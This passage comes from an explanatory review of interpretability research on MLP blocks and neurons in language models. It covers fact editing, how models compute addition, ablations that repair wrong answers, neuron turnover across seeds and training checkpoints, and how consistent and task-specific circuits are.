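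ROME may work almost anywhere because of how it chooses $v_*$. It searches for a block output that makes the model give the new answer, so a successful edit shows that the later layers can produce that answer from a suitable vector inserted at that point. The original model may never have used that route for the fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer overrides information the model gathers over many others. They find this surprising because later layers should depend on where information enters the stream. It is less surprising given the experiments of Lad and colleagues, in which models mostly kept working after neighbouring middle layers swapped places.

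These results also fit the conjecture that any middle block could hold any fact. If the conjecture is right, successfully editing a middle block can't show which block held the fact before the edit. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as informative about where MLP outputs contain factual information, but they object to treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact was stored, or using a fact's location to decide where to edit.

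GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may also be poor guides to newer model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on attention and MLP modules across several architectures. It confirmed that early MLP modules play a key part in factual recall in GPT-based models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models depended more on attention than on MLP modules. A researcher studying facts in a new model should therefore repeat the sweep, with attention included, before assuming that factual recall depends mainly on MLP blocks.

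### Which blocks add two numbers

Arithmetic is easier to study than facts because researchers can write down a correct computation and test for its intermediate steps. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used causal mediation analysis to identify components that language models use for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to work out what such components compute. They studied sums $a + b$ with both numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of these sums right.

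They first looked at how the model represents a number and found that a line plus several circles described it well:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{\,T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

The nine terms are one linear term plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods $T$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. Each cosine and sine pair places a number on a circle, like a position on a clock face. With $T = 10$, the number 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. The angles add to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. A model that can add angles on several of these circles at once can therefore work out the full sum.

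To find the blocks involved, they ran GPT-J on a corrupted sum $a' + b$, inserted MLP outputs from the clean sum $a + b$ at the last token, and measured how much the logit of the clean answer rose. They call this rise a logit difference, but it compares one answer's logit across two runs, not two answers in one run. They ranked the 28 MLP blocks by individual effect and then inserted the top blocks together. The 11 blocks in layers 14 to 27, excluding 15, 24 and 25, gave 95% of the effect of inserting all 28. Attention was more spread out, and 20 of the 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of inserting all heads.

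The 95% figure compares the effect of 11 blocks with that of all 28, not with a clean run, so it doesn't measure how much of the original behaviour the 11 blocks restore. The result shows that clean outputs from those blocks are enough for that effect, but it doesn't show that GPT-J needs every one of them to add. Some of them might only pass on a sum that earlier blocks had already computed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark addressed the last problem by examining the blocks' outputs and inputs. They replaced each block's output with the best-fitting helix for the sum. This worked increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18, where most of the blocks' effect went through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect went directly to the logits. They also examined the value that each neuron computes from the residual stream before its nonlinearity. These values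 depended mainly on $a$ and $b$ separately in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on $a + b$ in later layers.

The two measurements agree on a division of labour in which blocks up to layer 18 combine the numbers and later blocks turn the sum into an answer. This is much better evidence of computation than any drop in an ablation sweep, but it is still incomplete. Adding angles requires something like the identity

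$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step where the model carries it out. They know roughly which layers turn two numbers into their sum, but not how the neurons do it.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These answers have the right last digit, as expected if the model reads the circle with period 10 well but sometimes confuses neighbouring tens. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the sum needed a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause.

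The account only partly applies to Llama-3.1-8B. The model also represents numbers as helices, but the helix for the sum explained less of its behaviour at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model's gated MLP blocks may use a modified method. They also mention a competing account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in which models do arithmetic with many heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

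### From 28 blocks to 1% of neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested how many individual neurons the addition requires. Patching each neuron separately would have taken too many runs, so they ranked the neurons by attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching. They kept the top 4,587 neurons at the last token, about 1% of the model's 458,752, and set the rest to their mean activations. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. The patching experiments use only sums that GPT-J normally gets right, so the baseline is presumably 100% rather than the model's overall accuracy of 80.5%.

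The test shows that nearly all the variation in last-token neurons is dispensable for most sums. It doesn't show that the model could add if the 99% of neurons replaced by their means were deleted, because those means may still supply part of what the task needs, such as the signal that the answer should be a number. The remaining 1% also excludes neurons at the positions of $a$ and $b$, so the full circuit may be larger.

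Nearly three quarters of the selected neurons, about 3,400, were in the 11 blocks found earlier. They make up about 2% of the 180,224 neurons in those blocks, so a block can have a large effect on addition even though the great majority of its neurons matter little for it. The rest were in the 17 blocks that the block-level selection had left out. A sweep over blocks can miss such neurons because a few useful ones make little difference to the effect of a whole block.

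The choice of metric also mattered. Mean-ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it raised the logit a great deal on some prompts and hardly at all on others. They therefore chose the number of neurons by accuracy rather than by average logit.

### When removing a block repairs an answer

All the experiments so far were designed to find blocks that help a model answer correctly. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for blocks that prevent it from doing so. They collected questions on which a model ranks the right option first when it scores the listed options, but gives a wrong answer when it generates one directly. They chose this set of questions before intervening, then ablated one MLP block and counted how many of the answers became correct.

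The most striking result came from a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which they had pruned the smallest weights. Silencing the MLP block in layer 20 repaired 96.6% of its failures, with a sharp peak at that layer. A pruned Qwen2.5-7B had no such peak, and its repairs were spread over layers 12 and 16. In the main comparison, which covered six cases, one block repaired between 67.6% and 92.0% of the failures:

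| Model and test | Layer | Failures tested | Repaired by silencing MLP | Repaired by silencing attention | Repaired by silencing whole layer | Correct answers broken by silencing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 39 | 120 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 29 | 106 | 85.9% | 23.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT, LogiQA | 29 | 118 | 83.1% | 4.2% | 67.0% | 10.7% |
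| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PIQA | 10 | 40 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 20 | 145 | 67.6% | 33.8% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B pruned, PIQA | 20 | 150 | 92.0% | 36.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% |

LogiQA, PIQA and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice questions. "QAT" marks a version of Gemma trained to tolerate low-precision weights. The last column comes from a separate set of 34 to 150 questions that each model already answered correctly.

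That panel is essential because every answer in the failure set starts out wrong, so any disturbance that changes answers can only improve the score. PIQA offers two options per question, so an intervention that made a model choose at random would repair about half the failures and break about half the correct answers. Silencing the block in the pruned Llama repaired 92.0% of the failures and broke none of the correct answers, which rules out random guessing. Attention in the same layer is also a useful comparison, but its output may be smaller than the MLP block's. A size-matched control would settle whether the direction of the change matters.

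In a sweep, each of these blocks has a large negative drop on the failure set. The wrong answers depend on the block, but the block doesn't necessarily compute them. It could instead be passing on an error from an earlier layer or suppressing a correct answer that other components support. The block also isn't necessarily bad for the model in general, since the failures are a selected group of questions and the block might be useful on another task.

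Li and colleagues also pushed the block's output along a chosen direction to repair failures, and in the opposite direction to cause them. In Gemma 4 12B, these pushes repaired 95.0% of 40 failures and broke 97.5% of 40 correct answers, which is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model produces the answer it ranks first. In Qwen2.5-3B, they repaired 70.0% of failures but broke only 10.0% of correct answers. Across the six models in this test, which only partly overlap with those in the table, repairs ranged from 42.5% to 97.5% and induced failures from 10.0% to 97.5%. These rates may be somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues selected the size of the push in each case from three values.

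Finally, they tested whether a small part of the block was responsible by silencing only the 32 units that scored highest on a directional measure. In four of the six cases, this achieved at least 87.5% of the effect of silencing the whole block, while silencing random sets of 32 units had little effect. In the other two cases, it achieved 34.3% and 5.6%. Since silencing whole blocks repaired between 67.6% and 92.0% of failures, the 5.6% corresponds to repairing only about 4% to 5% of failures. The whole block was a reliable target in all six cases, but in those two, a researcher who silenced only the top 32 units would have missed most of the block's effect.

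## Why neuron-level readings change across seeds and training

In four of the six cases just described, silencing 32 high-scoring neurons had almost as much effect as silencing the whole block. A list of these neurons applies only to one checkpoint. The same model trained from another seed would need a different list, and so might the same model after another 50,000 training steps, even if its MLP blocks still did the same work. Comparisons across seeds have found few matching neurons. Studies that followed neurons through a single training run disagree about how many keep their roles.

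### How neurons can change while the block's output stays the same

An MLP block adds up its neurons' contributions, so renumbering the neurons doesn't change the block's output as long as each neuron keeps its own weights. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that in a gated block, this means moving a neuron's gate vector, input vector and output vector together. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per block, and the number of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits. Neuron 500 in one training run therefore has no particular connection with neuron 500 in another.

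Gated neurons can also change scale. Each neuron's input vector is part of a matrix that many papers call the up-projection. If we multiply this vector by any nonzero number $c$ and divide the neuron's output vector by $c$, the two changes cancel:

$$\text{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot c\,w^{\text{in}}_u)\,\frac{w^{\text{out}}_u}{c} = n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u$$

With $c = -1$, an activation of 3 becomes −3 and the output vector reverses, so the neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that each neuron in the block can have a different $c$. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this freedom to search for equivalent weights that take up less storage. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate vector cannot be rescaled this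 way, because doubling the input to Swish does not exactly double its output. Plain MLPs are more restricted. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) states that neurons with the ReLU nonlinearity, $\max(0, z)$, allow rescaling by positive numbers, while the GeLU neurons in GPT-2 allow no exact rescaling.

Neurons can also trade work with each other. Suppose two gated neurons have the same gate vector and the same output vector, but different input vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. Together they contribute

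$$\text{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,\big(x \cdot (w_1 + w_2)\big)\,w^{\text{out}},$$

which depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Training can shift weight from one neuron to the other without changing the block's output. On some input, their activations might start at 3 and 0, pass through 1.5 and 1.5, and end at 0 and 3. Zeroing the first neuron removes a contribution of 3 at the start, 1.5 halfway and nothing at the end. Zeroing the whole block removes the same total throughout. Real neurons are unlikely to match so exactly, but larger groups of neurons could trade work in roughly the same way.

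Renumbering and sign reversal help explain why two seeds give different lists, but not why a list would change gradually within one run. Swapping two neurons in small steps might take training through a point where both have the average of their weights, and the block would generally compute a different function there. Reversing a neuron's sign by rescaling would require $c$ to pass through zero, where the output vector would become infinitely long. Trades can happen gradually, so they can cause drift within a run as well as differences between seeds. A neuron's scale can also drift, as long as $c$ stays positive.

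Two models that compute the same function can diverge with further training. Kim analyses a tiny model whose output is the product of two weights. The product is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5. Adam, a common training algorithm, largely ignores the size of the gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. If that step subtracts 0.1 from each weight, the products become $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and $1.9 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. Kim also rescaled pairs of matrices in a checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million parameters. The loss barely changed at first, but after further training perplexity was 3.78 higher than in the control.

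### Few neurons match across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues got around the numbering problem by searching for each neuron's best match. They recorded the activations of every neuron in one GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$, they then found the most strongly correlated neuron $j$ anywhere in each of four models $m$ trained from other seeds. With so many candidates, some correlations will be fairly high by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, in which random mixtures of the neurons in each layer took the place of the neurons themselves:

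$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 models had the same architecture and training data, which made matches easier to find.

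The universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, and one responds to medical text. They are off most of the time and occasionally strongly on, whereas the inputs to other neurons' nonlinearities roughly follow a bell curve. A neuron that had a good match in one model tended to have good matches in the others. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average, so the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence between two particular runs.

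The remaining 98.7% of neurons may still do the same work across models. A function performed by a single neuron in one model might be spread across five in another, and a search for one-to-one matches would then find nothing even if the two blocks produced identical outputs. In gated models, such a search also needs to look for strong negative correlations, because a sign-reversed copy of a neuron has a correlation of −1 with the original. The best matches tended to lie at similar depths in the network, so a neuron's approximate layer carries over between seeds more often than the neuron itself.

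### A code model whose neurons kept changing

Within a single training run, each neuron keeps its index, so one can follow it directly from checkpoint to checkpoint. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a gated model with 24 layers and 147,456 neurons. The 35 checkpoints ran from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, with the learning rate held constant. Neuroscientists use "representational drift" for a change in which neurons carry a representation while an animal's behaviour stays the same.

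Wilam studied 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop. For each one, Wilam took every neuron's mean activation on the construct's first token when that token played its grammatical role, then subtracted the neuron's mean activation when the same token appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. Activations were in units of the neuron's usual spread on other code. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences, 7,373 in all, formed the construct's set.

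Such a set changes somewhat with the prompts, even if the model stays the same. To measure this noise, Wilam generated the prompts twice, keeping eight core pieces of code for each construct and changing the code around them. At a single checkpoint, the two resulting sets shared about 84% of their members. Wilam therefore subtracted the other 16% from every change measured between checkpoints.

The model's behaviour settled early. Wilam tracked the loss in 24 series, covering 16 constructs, at positions where the grammar fixes or narrows down the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. From 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through training, onwards, 20 series were flat, four rose and none fell. These counts depend on how much change still counts as flat, and under the strictest of nine settings 14 series counted as rising.

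The sets of neurons kept changing, and no construct's set met the rule for having settled. Just after 84 billion tokens, membership changed by 40 percentage points beyond the noise over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Near the end, it changed by 30 points beyond the noise over similar gaps. The largest possible change was about 73 to 80 points, judging from how little the sets of different constructs overlap. Sets of other sizes, from 744 to 14,424 neurons, changed at nearly the same relative rate.

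A result of zero is informative only if the rule could have detected settling. Wilam tested this by inserting artificial settlings into the real measurements at five points in training. The rule detected over 99% of abrupt settlings at every point between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected over 99% of gradual settlings inserted up to 500 billion tokens, but none inserted at 1 trillion or later, because those settlings were still incomplete when training ended. The rule detected no settling in 338 series without an inserted one.

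Wilam changed the rule for settling after seeing the data. Under the original rule, 12 constructs seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint, because the last checkpoints could be compared only with nearby ones, and sets always look more alike over short gaps. The corrected rule leaves settling at the last two checkpoints undetermined, which affected 159 constructs under one of the rule's two forms. The 30-point change near the end is stronger evidence than the count of zero, because it comes from comparing equal gaps and doesn't depend on a rule for settling.

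### What happens when the old set is removed

A change in membership could be only a change of labels, with the old neurons still performing the computation. Wilam tested this by removing sets of neurons and measuring how much more the loss rose than after removing random sets of the same size. The table gives medians over the constructs with suitable positions (16 for the current sets and 14 for the old one).

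| Set removed | Tokens trained when removed | Extra loss over random sets (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Current | 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| Current | 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Set from 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 |

By the end, only 14% of the old set's neurons were still in the current set. Removing the old set did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current one, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.77. Wilam concludes that the function has moved to the neurons in the current set, because the old set's effect is indistinguishable from a random set's (it was larger on 10 of 14 constructs, $p = 0.09$).

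That conclusion holds for the median but is too strong for some constructs. For four of the 14, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. If old sets were no different from random ones, each would have a 1 in 321 chance of this. Those four sets must either have kept part of their function or contain neurons that matter for code in general. The old neurons' median effect was 0.25 nats when they were current and 0.14 at the end, with wide, overlapping intervals. The difference between 0.14 and 0.40 comes more from growth in the current set's effect than from any decline in the old neurons' effect.

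### What could cause the drift

One of five possible causes Wilam discusses is random noise in training, which could push the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. A theory developed for two-layer networks predicts that this drift should be slower for inputs that appear often in training, but the sets for common constructs changed no more slowly than those for rare ones. Free drift should also keep a steady pace at a constant learning rate, but the change slowed down. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights in the one layer examined moved 0.65 times as far as a free random walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training.

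Neurons that belong to many sets changed least, although they should have changed most if later learning were pushing constructs off their neurons. Some evidence seemed to show that a neuron's meaning broadens towards related constructs while its original response weakens, but it disappeared once Wilam corrected for tokens that the related prompts shared. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, could also contribute, but OpenCoder's developers did not release the setting they used.

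Wilam considers it most likely that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and that training noise moves the model among them, much as in the trade between two neurons. In support of this, 57% of departures from a set ended with the neuron returning at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set. The median absence was 10,000 steps, and no complete set ever came back. This suggests that there is a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the sets keep drawing different members from it.

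The score uses activations in units of each neuron's own spread, so multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change its score. The turnover therefore can't come from positive rescaling, including the simplest trade, in which all of a neuron's activity shrinks in proportion. The neurons' responses to a construct must have changed relative to their other activity.

Wilam wrote this account after seeing the results and does not treat it as a finding. Change slowed for all 169 constructs on a training branch with a falling learning rate, but the mix of training data changed at the same time. Training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, would separate the two influences.

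All of these findings come from a single training run of one model, which one author analysed using their own measuring method. The prompts are synthetic Python, and the claims about loss and removal are based on 16 constructs with fairly rigid grammar. The first checkpoint is also too late to show how the sets formed.

### Factual neurons in a dense model and a mixture of experts

Turnover can be high even if one selects neurons by their effect on an answer. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo-7B, an ordinary "dense" model in which every token passes through the same MLP blocks, for 600,000 steps. They used 906 facts and simple associations, such as the capital of a country. Each neuron's score was the rise in the log-probability of the correct token $w$ when its contribution was added to the residual stream $x$:

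$$I(u) = \log p\big(w \mid x + n_u w^{\text{out}}_u\big) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

The top 1% of neurons at successive checkpoints had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 6%. The overlap peaked at 10.2% after 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9% by the end of training. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard overlap of 6% means they share about 11% of their members. Two random sets would share 1%, so the overlap is far above chance but still small.

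OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, behaved very differently. Its overlap fell to 17.1% at 200,000 steps and then rose to 44.2% by 1.2 million, so successive sets shared about 61% of their members. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, but OLMoE also had half as many layers, more training and a data mix with more code and mathematics. Its structure may also narrow the choice of neurons, because each token uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, and neurons in experts that never process these facts can't reach the top 1%. If the assignment of tokens to experts settles early, overlap will rise even if the top neurons within each expert keep changing.

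Removing the current top 1% of MLP neurons lowered the share of questions for which the model's top ten answers included the right one by 96% in OLMo and 35% in OLMoE. OLMo, the dense model, depended heavily on these top neurons even though the neurons in that group kept changing. Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the turnover, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

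The low overlap in OLMo is hard to interpret without a measure of noise. If two collections of facts gave sets with a Jaccard overlap of only 10% at the same checkpoint, most of the apparent change over training would be due to the choice of facts. Wilam criticizes earlier studies in general for not measuring this noise.

### Neurons that kept their place

The strongest evidence for persistence comes from a study of how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" but "The keys to the cabinet are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M through 143,000 training steps. Pythia-1B had learned the task by step 2,000, when it got both members of a sentence pair right 99.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% at the end of training.

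At each checkpoint, they ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's token by an attribution score, which is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their means had to remove at least half the preference. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the other subject had to produce at least half the change caused by swapping the whole sentence.

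In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 31 by the end. Of the 21 neurons, 18 were still in the final group. (The paper's hand-built circuit also has 18 neurons, but it is a different set, because eight of them are at the position where the model predicts the verb.) Most Pythia-410M seeds showed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues found that in the median seed, 85% of the neurons in the group at its smallest were in it at every checkpoint from step 8,000 on.

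Attention was less stable. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject's number early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many neurons that had worked through a layer 15 head began to work through the layer 13 head instead. A neuron can therefore stay on the list while the head it works through changes. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

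Two seeds of Pythia-410M were exceptions. In both, training loss rose suddenly, and the group of agreement neurons grew sharply around the same time. In one, the final group shared none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000, although the disturbance had not harmed agreement. In the other, only 1 of 35 remained, and the model lost much of its ability to do the task before relearning it. The first case shows that a model can replace every neuron in such a group and still make verbs agree.

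Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, identified universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using the method of Gurnee and colleagues on 5 million tokens. Between 4.7% and 5.7% of neurons were universal at each checkpoint. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers this share was above 90%.

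This measure favors stable neurons. Training reliably produces the neurons that appear in several independently trained models, so it's not surprising that further training preserves them. The measure also tests only whether a neuron is still universal. In principle, a neuron could match one set of counterparts at step 100,000 and another at step 200,000, and count as persistent even though its role had changed.

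Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the models' MLP neurons. It needs replication, but the persistence figure doesn't depend on it.

### How both results could be true

Part of the disagreement lies in the arithmetic of overlap. Yao and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of neurons in either set, and Wilam counts how much of the earlier set has left. All three calculations can use the same counts from Pythia-1B:

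| Steps | Earlier set | Later set | Shared | Share of smaller set kept | Jaccard overlap | Share of earlier set lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 555 | 83 | 70 | 84% | 12% | 87% |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 83 | 42 | 40 | 95% | 47% | 52% |
| 8,000 to 18,000 | 42 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 18,000 to 50,000 | 21 | 41 | 20 | 95% | 48% | 5% |
| 50,000 to 143,000 | 41 | 31 | 29 | 94% | 67% | 29% |

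Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, the neuron sets look highly stable by one measure and almost completely replaced by another. Both results are correct, because the set shrank to a sixth of its size and most of the neurons in the smaller set had been in the larger one. But the change in size doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since after step 18,000 Pythia-1B's set kept most of its members by every measure except Jaccard overlap, which the set's changing size lowers.

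Set size probably matters more. If 20 neurons in OpenCoder never changed their response to a construct, they would make up only 0.3% of Wilam's set, and turnover among the other 7,353 would hide them. Many of those others may contribute little and stay near the cut-off, where a slight change in activation moves them in or out of the set. About a third of the turnover came from neurons that crossed the cut-off by a small margin. Wilam found the same rate of change in smaller sets, but the smallest still had 744 neurons, so this result doesn't show what happens to the top 20 or 30.

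The rule for selecting neurons also affects stability. Wilam chose neurons that respond to a construct, whether or not the model uses their output. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect, then kept only as many as an intervention required. Their attribution score also stays the same when a gated neuron is rescaled or its sign is reversed, because the activation and its gradient change by reciprocal factors. Wang and colleagues also chose neurons by their effect but found little overlap in OLMo, so this rule does not guarantee stability. Their sets had about 3,500 neurons, which again suggests that set size matters.

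Widely spaced checkpoints miss neurons that leave and return in between. If absences are as short as those in OpenCoder, comparing checkpoints 100,000 steps apart could miss many of them. But longer gaps also allow more lasting change to build up. In OpenCoder, lasting change had the larger effect, since sets 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart overlapped less than sets 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart. Coarse spacing alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the high persistence in GPT-2 small.

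The period of training a study covers also affects the comparison. If Pythia-1B kept no more than 18 of the 555 agreement neurons it had at step 2,000, it would have lost 97% of them by the end of training, but mostly because the sets became smaller. A study that starts after this shrinkage will find that a larger share of neurons persists than one that includes it.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies also used different models, tasks and data. Applying both selection rules to the same checkpoints would be a better test. If OpenCoder's 30 most influential neurons for a construct stayed the same while its set of 7,373 changed, the two lines of evidence would be consistent.

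### Testing whether a set of neurons is stable

Before relying on a list of neurons at a later checkpoint, a researcher can test it in the model at hand. She first fixes the selection rule and the size of the set. At the earlier checkpoint, she then measures the set twice, using two separate collections of prompts for the same task. Let $o_{\text{same}}$ be the share of neurons that these two sets have in common, and $o_{\text{later}}$ the share that the earlier set has in common with one measured at the later checkpoint. The change beyond noise is

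$$E = (1 - o_{\text{later}}) - (1 - o_{\text{same}}) = o_{\text{same}} - o_{\text{later}}.$$

If the two sets from the same checkpoint share 84% of their neurons and the sets from different checkpoints share 54%, then $E$ is 30 percentage points. Without the repeated measurement, the change would look like 46 points. The comparison between checkpoints should also use different prompts, so that it contains the same noise. She should repeat the measurement at the later checkpoint too, because the noise may have changed.

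The two collections should differ from each other as much as the prompts on which Wilam later wants to use the list. Her two collections shared their core pieces of code, so comparing them measured only the noise from the surrounding code. Collections with different cores would probably have overlapped less, leaving a smaller change to attribute to training.

The next step is to ablate the old set in the new model and compare the drop with the drops from ablating the current set, chosen by the same rule, and random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Matching the number per layer ensures that a few sensitive layers can't account for the difference. If the old set does as much damage as the current one, the list is still usable, even if many of its members have changed. If it does no more damage than the random sets, the list is out of date. The intervals have to be narrow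 enough to separate these outcomes, and for some of Wilam's constructs they were too wide.

The old set also needs testing at its own checkpoint, since a set that never mattered would look outdated in the new model. Splitting the old set into neurons that are still in the current set and neurons that have left makes the result clearer. In OpenCoder, the 14% that remained could have caused much of the old set's effect. Ablating only the 86% that left would show whether those neurons still have any effect.

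A list of neurons from one seed has no meaning in a model trained from another seed until the researcher matches neurons between the two models. She can match them by correlation on one collection of text, counting strong negative correlations as matches in gated models, and then ablate the matched set on task prompts not used for matching. Matching will fail for most lists, because only about 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds.

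## Choosing between blocks, neurons and groups of neurons

A useful unit should let researchers check a finding across seeds and checkpoints of a model, and it should separate one task from another. Blocks look safer by the first criterion because every seed and checkpoint has an MLP block in layer 10, whereas a finding about neuron 500 can rarely be checked in all of them. Li and Subramani measured both properties in the same models.

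### Consistency and specificity

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they gave every unit an attribution score and listed the top 10%. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of an example's list $C_i$ that the circuit covers:

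$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Li and Subramani used attention heads and MLP blocks as the units in one version and neurons in the other. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's output between a clean and a corrupted prompt by a gradient averaged over five points between the two. RelP needs only one gradient calculation, which treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants.

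They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with zeroing a random set of other units, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop on task $A$ when task $B$'s circuit is missing. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap with zeros (points) | Specificity gap with means (points) |
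|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Different examples of a task rely on mostly the same heads and blocks, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but they include only a small share of the neurons listed for any one example. Mean ablation shows the same pattern as zero ablation. The performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on the scoring method.

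The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps for the other three models are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The indirect-object task is also an exception, because zeroing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

### Why the component circuits overlap

The number of MLP blocks explains part of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks in total, so each example's list has about 24 components, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selected were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. If all 24 are blocks, any two lists must share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks are, so both reuse within a task and overlap between tasks will be high.

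In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only 4% of the components, but each EAP-IG circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 blocks. The addition circuit contains all 28, which leaves none for a matching random control. Zeroing more than half of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on most tasks. Zeroing either the task's own circuit or another task's could then push accuracy close to the lowest possible value, which would keep the specificity gap small even if some blocks were specialised.

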